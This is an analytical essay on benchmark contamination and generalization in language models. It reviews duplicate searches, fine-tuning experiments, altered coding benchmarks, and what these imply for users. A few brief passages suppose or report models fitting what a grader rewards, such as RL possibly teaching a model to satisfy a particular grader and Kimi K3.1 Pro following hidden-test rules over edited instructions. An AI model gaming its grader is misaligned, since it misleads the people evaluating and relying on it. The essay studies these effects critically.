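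*ARC-AGI-3* does include a numerical test of novelty, though only for comparing the games with one another. If a single program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end, the games are probably too similar. With A and B for the lengths of the separate solutions and J for the joint one, this means

J ≤ ½ × (A + B)

This test is very lenient. Suppose the solutions to two games are 100 and 200 lines long, and the longer one solves both. Then J is 200, which is more than half their combined length of 300, so the games still count as distinct. If every program is as short as possible, only games with the same solution can fail the test. Real programs are rarely that short, so the test may reject more pairs in practice, but the example shows that a fixed criterion can still be a poor one.

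Developers can train for a criterion once it is public. Test designers can get around this by publishing the rule and hiding the problems, as in ARC-AGI-3, although its 25 public games are enough for a company to see what to imitate.

Defenders of the models change their criteria too. When a model fails, they often blame the format of the test or the harness. OpenAI did this when GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly, but it tested the explanation by changing two settings and running the games again, and the score tripled. Critics who attribute a success to familiarity need a similar experiment. They could take a model whose training data is public, remove everything that resembles the puzzles from that data, retrain the model and measure how far the score falls.

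## How far practised skill carries beyond the practised test

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for equivalents of benchmark items, then gave the model extra practice on such problems and measured how far the gains extended. This was cheaper than removing a whole kind of problem from the training set and training a large model again. Their results are mixed, but they are the most direct evidence on what practice with similar problems teaches.

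### Looking for duplicates in Olmo 3's data

The search covered a 1% random sample of the pretraining text and all of the data from the later stages of training, about 260 gigabytes. The researchers wanted to find duplicates of items from MuSR, ZebraLogic, MBPP and CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. Nobody can read that much text, so they used an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for a test item and a training example, their cosine similarity is

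cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other, as they are for identical texts. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of examples in each of five training datasets and picked either the closest 100 or a random 100. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each one was a semantic duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones Flash had flagged.

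The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. The benchmark's solution puts the lists on a stack and takes them off one at a time. The matching text in Olmo 3's data is a function that goes through a list and calls itself whenever it finds another list inside. The two programs work differently and share few words, but a model that has learned to write the second can pass the test.

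Almost any Python course might include flattening a list as an exercise. People can agree on every fact about this pair and still disagree about whether to call it contamination or education. The MBPP result may therefore mainly show that the benchmark's problems are standard exercises, which any large collection of code will contain. The judges also counted a training example as a duplicate if it supplied the key insight for a test problem, but good textbooks supply such insights too.

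Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates that they had labelled by hand. But errors in the other direction matter too, because a single false match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second judge presumably caught many of these mistakes. If 1.4% of non-duplicates still got through, though, and the errors were independent, the share of problems with at least one false match among 100 candidates would be

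1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

That is as high as the figure for CodeForces. A safer number is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was a duplicate, because false matches can explain only a small part of it. The MBPP result is reliable because about 40% of the candidates for a typical problem were duplicates.

### Why filters leave them in

The researchers also reproduced the filters that several developers use to remove test material, and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had found.

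| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The comparison is slightly biased against the filters. The Olmo team had already cleaned its data by similar methods, so the remaining duplicates were probably the kind that such methods miss. Still, a filter that compares wording cannot detect that the two list-flattening programs solve the same task.

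A filter that caught every semantic duplicate of MBPP's problems would have to delete every explanation of how to flatten a list, along with much of the rest of elementary programming. A model trained on the remaining data would give a purer measurement of generalization, but it would probably be worse at programming.

### Practising on half a benchmark

For the main experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split three of the benchmarks in half. The practised halves contained 125 items from MuSR, 500 from ZebraLogic and 210 from MBPP. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on the problems and on worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some copies practised on the exact items and others on reworded duplicates. To check whether any gain extended further, the researchers paired each benchmark with a second one as a control: TrueDetective for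 MuSR, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where there was no practice, the score covers the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Practice material | Practised half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
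| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, altered and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, even training on exact copies of half the test items raised scores on the held-out half as much as on the practised half, so memorizing individual answers can't explain the gain. The model had apparently learned a way of working through this type of story.

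Surprisingly, 125 stories were enough. The worked solutions may have taught more than the stories, because the gains were even larger when a better model wrote the solutions. Or perhaps Olmo already had most of the ability and only needed to learn what MuSR required, like the small Llama model that improved greatly after Wang and Heckel showed it one solved problem. If so, the practice taught little reasoning that could carry over to other tasks.

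ZebraLogic's puzzles give clues from which the solver has to work out, for example, which person lives in which house. Training on reworded duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that stacking several changes took both the puzzles and Claude's reasoning too far from the test. These results are hard to interpret because ZebraLogic items had already leaked into Olmo's training, but they do show that training on similar problems doesn't automatically raise a score.

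On MBPP, exact copies added 16.6 points to the practised half and only 2.4 to the held-out half, so most of that gain was memorization. Reworded duplicates added 8.7 points to the practised half and 7.2 to the held-out half. (The "17pp vs 9pp" in the paper's introduction compares exact copies with reworded duplicates on the practised half, not the two halves.) Changing the wording seems to have pushed the model towards learning how to solve the problems. With so few items, however, the 7.2-point rise is only about one and a half times its standard error, treating the two scores as independent, so it could be chance.

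Practice on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed MuSR scores and raised MBPP scores by an insignificant 2.4 points, but ZebraLogic scores fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. Most of the non-duplicate texts closest to ZebraLogic were far easier puzzles of the same type, so the ZebraLogic result is the study's closest test of practice on problems that resemble the test but don't give away its solution. Scores may have fallen because the model picked up habits that suit easy puzzles and fail on hard ones.

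### Controls that could hardly move

Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization. There is good evidence on MuSR that the gains extended to held-out items. The evidence that they did not extend beyond the benchmark depends on three controls, two of which were poorly suited to testing this.

TrueDetective is similar enough to MuSR in subject to be a reasonable comparison, but Olmo scored only 28% on it, and guessing would have scored about 24%. Scores on a test that hard can stay flat even if a model's reasoning has improved. Olmo had plenty of room to improve on ARC-Challenge, but there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to teach school science.

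HumanEval was the only control on which transfer could easily have shown up, because it was both closely related to the practised benchmark and well within the model's range. Like MBPP, it asks for short Python functions. After practice on reworded MBPP problems, Olmo's HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than its MBPP score did. The rise is about 2.2 times its standard error, again treating the scores as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

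A supporter of the recall view could reasonably reply that MBPP and HumanEval are so alike that a duplicate of an MBPP problem might also be a duplicate of a HumanEval problem. In that case, the model was still being tested on what it had practised, and its score would have risen on both benchmarks without any real transfer. Searching the practice set for HumanEval's problems would show whether this happened. Until then, the result is evidence against the claim that the gains are confined to a single benchmark, but not against the claim that they are confined to short programming exercises.

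The researchers say their controls are imperfect and the flat scores are only weak evidence against transfer. They recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark score also report a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning a model on nothing but duplicates is very different from ordinary training, in which duplicates are scattered thinly among other material. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how common they are. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of the training examples were duplicates, which gives

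0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's data. They then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each of the 125 stories in the practised half. The table shows how far the models that had seen duplicates led the clean ones after ten passes through the data.

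| Model | Lead on practised half | Lead on held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

At least two-thirds of the benefit extended to stories that the models hadn't practised in any form. In the two Qwen models, practising exact copies helped on the held-out half about as much as practising reworded ones. Olmo gained nothing there from exact copies, but the difference between exact and reworded practice wasn't statistically significant.

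This dose is less realistic than it sounds, because the rate comes from MBPP. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's real training data, so a realistic dose for MuSR would have been close to zero. The rate is also odd. If each of about 420 MBPP problems had its own duplicates at 4 in 10,000, they would make up some 17% of all the training data. Either many examples count as duplicates of several problems at once or the estimate is too high. The experiment is better evidence of what a small proportion of duplicates can do than of how much duplicates have raised any published score.

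There is also reason for some caution about Olmo's lead. The two versions were level on held-out stories after five passes, and the gap at ten passes arose partly because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The clean versions of the Qwen models, trained on ordinary examples with no MuSR duplicates, gained about 8 points in accuracy on held-out stories, nearly as much as the further gain from adding duplicates. Some of this improvement may come from learning to answer questions at all, since these were base models, but it suggests that general practice carries over to some extent. Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective after training on duplicates, although scores on that control had stayed flat in the main experiment.

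Spiesberger and colleagues warn that people could misread their paper as "debunking" what language models can do and grow complacent about the effects of AI. They describe benchmark gains as partly shallow but not illusory. They also point out that the search was possible only because of the Olmo team's openness, so there is no reason to think that Olmo's data are worse than anyone else's.

### Choosing pretraining text to match the tests

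A few hundred practice problems added after pretraining might have narrow effects. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple worked on a much larger scale, selecting the pretraining text by how closely it resembled benchmark questions.

They used an embedding model to compare more than 14,000 benchmark examples with 10 million web documents. Each benchmark example i ranked all the documents by similarity, and a document d received the score

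S(d) = maxᵢ v(rᵢ(d))

where rᵢ(d) is the rank that example i gave it and v is higher for better ranks. A document therefore needed to be very close to one benchmark example, and it didn't matter how far it was from the rest. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognize the top tenth of these documents, applied it to the whole collection, and usually kept the highest-scoring 10% of the text. They took their examples only from the benchmarks' training sets, and removed documents that shared runs of words with the test sets.

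Researchers trained over 500 models with different amounts of computing and compared several ways of choosing the training data. Choosing text to match ten standard benchmarks gave the same scores on those benchmarks as DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered collection, using a little under half the computing. Scores improved on nine of the ten.

Benchmark results also shaped DCLM-Baseline. Its developers tried out different examples of "high-quality" text and kept the ones that led to better scores. The comparison is therefore between a developer who aims at the tests openly and one who fits the data to them by trial and error, the less visible route that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe.

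The results on benchmarks that the data wasn't selected to match matter more for the dispute. Models trained on data matched to the ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten but had weaker abilities elsewhere. The researchers then trained models on data matched to 39 other benchmarks. On the original ten, these models still equalled or beat models trained on conventionally filtered data.

This is real evidence that broad preparation transfers further than narrow preparation, but the practised and unpractised tests were still fairly similar. Although the researchers excluded any benchmark that overlapped with the ten, another multiple-choice test of general knowledge can be quite similar to MMLU without sharing any questions.

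The study also seems to contradict Spiesberger and colleagues, who found that text merely similar to test items didn't help. In Apple's experiment, even the top-ranked documents had only moderate similarity to any benchmark example, around 0.5, though the two studies used different embedding models, so their similarity scores aren't directly comparable. The amount of text could explain the difference. Reading a few hundred pages about history won't noticeably improve someone's score in a general-knowledge quiz, but spending years reading the right kind of books probably will.

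Some of the gain on the ten targeted benchmarks may also have come from semantic duplicates of test items in the training data. Ranking text by its similarity to benchmark questions is very close to the method Spiesberger and colleagues used to find such duplicates, so it could easily have pulled them in. A filter that looks for shared runs of words would leave most of them there. This explanation is less plausible for models whose data matched the other 39 benchmarks.

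### Familiar coding tasks with small changes

Another way to measure how far a skill carries is to keep the model the same and change the test. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which slightly alters coding tasks that models may know well. The original tasks come from DeepSWE, which *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 software projects in five programming languages. Its hand-written checks are meant to accept any program that behaves as requested. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and checks to match. They reported that many models' scores fell sharply.

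*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), from researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, repeated the comparison in November on two recent models.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. They call this "benchmaxxing", which covers practising on similar problems, tuning a model to a benchmark's answer format and guessing what its grader rewards, all without using the test items. But a drop on its own doesn't show that a model was prepared in any of these ways. An extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong, even for a programmer who has never seen the original task. Without knowing how much harder the changes made the tasks, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to familiarity.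 Models that finished training before DeepSWE's release, around June 2026, would make a useful comparison. If their scores fell just as far, the added difficulty would explain the drop.

Both models also kept over 80% of their original success rate. If they had mainly been reproducing stored solutions, nearly all of those solutions should have failed once the checks required something else. In most cases, the two models followed the new instructions, whatever they had learned about the originals. GPT-4's performance, by contrast, collapsed on renamed planning problems.

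In some cases, practised skill may not carry beyond the practised test. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench as if they were part of its instructions. When someone edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one. This looks like the kind of habit that Ryle said drill produces.

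The Xinxu AI and GAIR researchers also repeated this test. The newer model's output included apparent hidden rules while it worked on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers had the model list its instructions for a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, the list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. That example isn't conclusive, because the model could have learned the ranges for choral voices from music textbooks. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the difference between the two versions of Kimi.

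They call this second problem, training on the test items themselves, "benchleaking", and they found much stronger evidence of it in some base models. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test items that were not in its input, reproducing 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions along with their correct final answers.

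When the researchers marked every item the model reproduced as wrong, its score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score includes this penalty and doesn't estimate the model's ability, because only 19.9% of the items could still earn a mark. The scores imply that the model got about 92% of the reproduced items right and 86% of the others. The 86% may not reflect skill on unfamiliar problems, because those items come from the same test set and the model may well have trained on them too without being able to repeat them word for word. Researchers can't use a test set that has leaked this badly to measure how far the model's skill carries.

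Two of the four base models in the study, from DeepSeek and Tencent, had smaller leaks, losing only about 1.5 points on average across 20 benchmarks under the same penalty.

### What seems to decide how far practice carries

Varied practice material probably helps skill carry over to other tests. Olmo scored 67.0% on HumanEval after training on reworded MBPP problems, compared with 49.2% after training on exact copies. Apple's models gained broadly useful abilities when their training data was matched to 39 benchmarks, and narrower abilities when it was matched to ten. A model trained on many forms of the same task can't rely on any one wording, so it has more to gain from learning what the forms have in common.

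But variety isn't enough. On MuSR, copies worked as well as rewordings, and on ZebraLogic the most varied duplicates did the most harm. Changing a puzzle can also introduce errors into it or its worked solution. A developer who generates a hundred variants of every problem may therefore be training the model on useful examples or slightly wrong ones, and can find out which only by testing it on something else.

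How much the new task differs from the practised ones clearly matters too. Gains often carried over almost fully to new items of the same kind, and programming practice seems to have helped with a related set of programming exercises. Small changes to a coding task lowered the models' success rate by about a fifth, assuming the altered tasks were no harder. The chess model, which faced much stranger changes, could still make legal moves but rarely found good ones. These results fit a gradual decline better than a sharp boundary, but they come from different models and kinds of task, and no common scale measures how far each new task was from the practised ones. The easy logic puzzles also show that problems can look similar to the test items and still be poor practice for them.

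Model size may also matter. Apple's researchers found that small models did best on a narrow selection of data, while larger models benefited from more diversity. They put the best share of the available text at about 3% for a modest amount of compute and about 30% for a thousand times as much. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems, which also train on far more varied material. Their main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might have had larger or smaller effects.

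The most important question these studies leave open is the effect of reinforcement learning (RL). Sutskever suspects that RL makes models too narrowly focused, and much of the recent training on similar problems uses it. Spiesberger and colleagues had models imitate worked solutions, Apple's researchers changed the pretraining text, and the MaxxBench comparisons tested finished models whose training is largely secret. A model that finds its own solutions by trial and reward might learn more general methods than one that copies Claude's solutions, or it might just learn what satisfies a particular grader. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same problems, some copies by imitation and others by RL, and compare them on a related benchmark where the model has room to improve.

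## What each view implies for using a system

People who use a language model at work may not need its skills to extend to tasks unlike those it was trained on. If developers could train models on every common task, any failure to generalize beyond them would matter much less to users than to researchers.

### Making ordinary work familiar

Instead of trying to make models generalize widely, developers could bring all common tasks in-distribution, so that ordinary work always resembles something in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues call this a fundamental objection to their own project. The sources they cite for the idea include a July 2024 post by Chollet and *Questionable practices in machine learning*, a 2024 paper by Gavin Leech and colleagues. Leech also co-supervised the study of semantic duplicates, so the objection comes partly from inside the team.

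In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet criticized language models for mostly retrieving memorized procedures. He wrote that the only way to make them somewhat useful is therefore to train them on a "dense sampling" of everything there is to know and do. He compared them to studious pupils who can't deviate from what they have memorized, and asked whether you would rather hire them or the classmates who improvise. For a job that rarely changes, the studious pupil may be a good choice. Chollet had more or less granted this a few months earlier, in a remark that Willison quotes, when he said that usefulness across "a set of known, fixed scenarios" doesn't require intelligence.

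Learning theory also gives the strategy some support, because training a system on a wider range of tasks makes its held-out score a good guide to its performance on more tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection as valid, but they argue that developers who take this route should say openly that they have departed from the usual assumption that training and test problems are strictly separate. They add that even a model that fills the gaps between its training examples perfectly may not be a practical substitute for one that can handle tasks outside the range of those examples. This second point matters more to users, and how much it matters depends on how much of their work falls outside that range.

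### One training run for every copy

Training a model on a task is expensive, but the developer has to do it only once, because every copy of the model has whatever the original learned. A person who learns to build financial models in a spreadsheet can't copy the skill into anyone else's head. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes how supporters of this approach answer the complaint that models need perhaps a million times as much data as people. They say it hardly matters, because developers can spread the cost of training over billions of user sessions.

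If F is the cost of preparing a model for a task and n is the number of times people use the skill, the preparation costs

F / n

per use. Suppose that F is $500,000. If people use the skill 10 million times, each use costs 5 cents, which is a bargain for almost any office task. If they use it 2,000 times, each use costs $250, and it is probably cheaper to ask a colleague. The economic case is therefore very strong for common tasks and weak for rare ones, even if the model could learn both equally well.

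### Tasks that belong to one workplace

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that most jobs include many rare tasks. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning and that "we could easily train for that".

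Patel thought this reply missed that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so a model trained on another laboratory's slides might not work on hers, and next week she will have a different small task. Patel thinks people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and on what they have learned at that workplace, so developers can't automate even one whole job by training a fixed set of skills in advance.

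Patel also argues that if AI companies expected models to learn on the job soon, they wouldn't pay for RL environments that teach a model to use a web browser or Excel. This argument is weaker than the macrophage example, because even if a model could learn Excel in an afternoon, a company might still prefer to teach it once rather than have millions of users each spend an afternoon on it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, so the spending is weak evidence of how well the companies expect their models to generalize.

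In the later essay, Patel adds that some common work can't easily be turned into practice material, however much developers spend. Trial and reward works well only if the model can attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents from going through its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but nobody can replay an election or a court case, and the result may come months after the decisions that produced it. Models can still learn something about such work from books and case reports, but Patel's argument implies that they will struggle to become very good at it.

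Preparing a model may also become much cheaper. Patel expects rapid progress once models can themselves build accurate copies of applications, and he speculates about models that write simulations of one user's work and practise in them. If this cut the cost of preparing a model for the macrophage task from $500,000 to $1,000, preparation would cost 50 cents per use over 2,000 uses.

A biologist might not need a training run if she could show the model a few dozen labelled slides along with her question. Patel grants that models have become better at learning within a session, but he doubts whether they can keep what they learn. In his example, Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much information per token of its current session as it retained per token of its training data. A session can't grow forever at that rate, and what the model learns in it is lost unless someone finds a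 good way to store it in the model's weights.

According to Patel, the companies' larger bet is that practice in thousands of varied environments will give models a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills. Unlike the claim that training can cover all common tasks, this bet depends on models coping with tasks that training missed. Patel calls it an open empirical question, and the transfer experiments give it only modest support.

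### Familiar steps and finished jobs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the share of familiar work matters so much. Suppose that a system gets 95% of familiar steps right and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If f is the share of steps that are familiar, its average success rate per step is

p = 0.95 × f + 0.50 × (1 − f)

When 90% of the steps are familiar, p is 90.5%. When half are familiar, it is 72.5%. In both cases, the system would score 95% on a benchmark made up entirely of familiar steps.

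Most jobs take several steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing correctly is p¹⁰. That is about 37% in the first workplace and 4% in the second. If every step were familiar, it would still be only about 60%.

The system's developer might raise the success rate on familiar steps to 99% through more practice, or the rate on unfamiliar steps to 90% through better generalization.

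| Chance of completing all ten steps | 90% of steps familiar | 50% of steps familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 37% | 4% |
| Familiar steps raised to 99% | 54% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar steps raised to 90% | 57% | 46% |

More practice at the same tasks helps almost as much as better generalization when nearly all the work is familiar, but it is almost useless when half the work is unfamiliar. Covering all common tasks works by moving a workplace from the right-hand column to the left, which would raise the original system's chance from 4% to 37%.

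Real jobs don't follow the formula exactly. If every job has exactly nine familiar steps and one unfamiliar one, the chance of completing a job falls from 37% to 32%. If one job in ten has only unfamiliar steps and the rest have only familiar ones, the system completes 54% of jobs with the same 90.5% success rate per step. A system that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better than any of these figures.

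A user could also take over the steps that are unfamiliar to the model. If the user always got them right, the chance of success in the second workplace would rise from 4% to 78%. But the user has to recognize those steps, and an unfamiliar step can look like a familiar one, as in the egg problem with the broken boxes.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual tasks. They point out that a model's score of 79.8% on a mathematics contest is little help in predicting whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. They rate each task's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, and work out from a model's results how high a demand it can meet on each scale. A model that can manage only level 2 in logical reasoning will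 probably fail a task that needs level 4, however strong it is on the other scales.

One of the scales is atypicality, because a model may succeed on a common problem only because it has seen a similar one. Another is volume, which accounts for tests made harder by putting ten simple sums in one question and requiring all ten answers to be right. For 15 language models, these ratings gave better predictions than the alternatives tested, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. However, a language model produces the ratings, and it can only estimate how unusual a problem is in general, not whether a particular commercial model was trained on similar ones. The test tasks also came from benchmarks, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work in an office.

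### Agents with a research question of their own

Sutskever wondered why models do so well on evaluations while their economic impact lags, and some studies from 2026 directly examine work that differs from a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

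Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and further credit for running experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6. The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

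The research judgement was much worse. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could ask for AI reviews of their drafts, and their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

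Someone who expects practised skill to be narrow would predict roughly this result, since developers train systems heavily on engineering tasks that a program can grade and can't easily train them the same way to choose a research direction. But the study wasn't designed to test that explanation, and there are several others.

- The supporting software may have held the agents back. A bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had in its context.
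- The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation.
- The original authors had taken months. No group of people attempted the same questions in six days with the same budget.
- The agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.
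- There were only two questions, and the team that led the study is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss most of these. To check the supporting software, they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same failures. Unlike the agents in the main runs, this one spent its whole $3,000, in just over two days. The unspent budgets in the main runs make it less likely that a shortage of resources caused the poor results. The reviewers' bias probably doesn't explain them either, because the agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms.

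The results are good evidence that these agents couldn't do this kind of research unaided, but weaker evidence about why. The questions were new, long and vague, and had no automatic grader, and any of these could have caused the failure. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that length alone isn't the problem, since a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Researchers could learn more by giving the same agents an equally new question whose answer a program can check. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, and the team plans to test stronger models.

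### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much larger body of ordinary work, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how work changed for developers who began using AI tools and for similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

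Finished work rose much less. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no rise in overall app use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to a human bottleneck, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it. Another possible explanation is that models are good at the practised part of programming and bad at the rest. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0 they can't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean they can do so more easily.

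The standard economic formula for two inputs shows how strong the effect is at 0.25. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight, which is an invented assumption:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If coding rises by 180%, C becomes 2.8 and, with H unchanged, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of coding would raise it by 26%. A large gain in one step can therefore produce a small gain in finished software even if the AI's code is excellent, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the AI's skill is narrow.

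The gap could have other causes. Programmers may save their work in smaller pieces when an agent writes it, which would raise the count of changes without producing more software. Some new projects may not have been released yet. App users have limited time, so total use could stay flat even if the new apps were very good. Matching also can't remove every difference between early adopters and other programmers. A critic can still say that people remain the bottleneck partly because current systems can't take over the deciding and checking. That may be true, but confirming it would require measuring how well the systems do those tasks.

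### Trying a system on one's own work

Fodor describes interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks when deciding what to adopt or develop. Most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks, and found it hard to connect the questions with what their customers wanted. Their complaint is about the choice of questions, so it would apply even to a model that had not trained on similar problems.

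The obvious remedy is a trial on the user's own recent work, chosen at random so that the awkward cases aren't left out. A small trial can rule out only large failure rates. If a system really fails on 10% of jobs, the chance that it gets through 30 of them without a failure is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

After 30 successes in a row, a user can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 10%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, the user needs about 300 successes in a row. The result applies only to the model tested and to work like the sample, so the user needs a new trial if the developer replaces the model or the office takes on a new kind of job.

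For open-ended work, a user can try the method of Kirgis and colleagues on a small scale. The user gives the system a task that staff have finished but whose results were never published, then asks the people who did it to grade the system's work. Mixing in some unlabeled human work would reduce the bias that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers may have had.

A low benchmark score needs checking too. Some models in Wang and Heckel's clinical test looked much weaker than they were until they were trained on similar problems, so a user who rejects a model on its published score may reject the better one. The table gives the most useful check for each view. The four checks are compatible, so someone who is unsure which view is right can run them all.

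| View | What a high score lets a user expect | Failure to look for | Check before relying on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skill is competence | A similar success rate on new tasks from the same range | Work outside that range, or long jobs that one bad step ruins | Try a random sample of your own recent jobs, from start to finish |
| Practice yields recall | Success on tasks close to well-known ones | The usual answer to a task whose details have changed | Change a detail so that the right answer changes but the task gets no harder |
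| Skill is not intelligence | Good results while the work stays the same | Failure to adapt to a new tool or rule | Invent a house rule, explain it once and count the corrections the system needs |
| Comparisons need equal practice | Little about which of two models is better, unless both had the same preparation | A model that wins because it knows the test's format | Give both models the same examples, or the same fine-tuning if you plan to fine-tune, and compare them on your own tasks |
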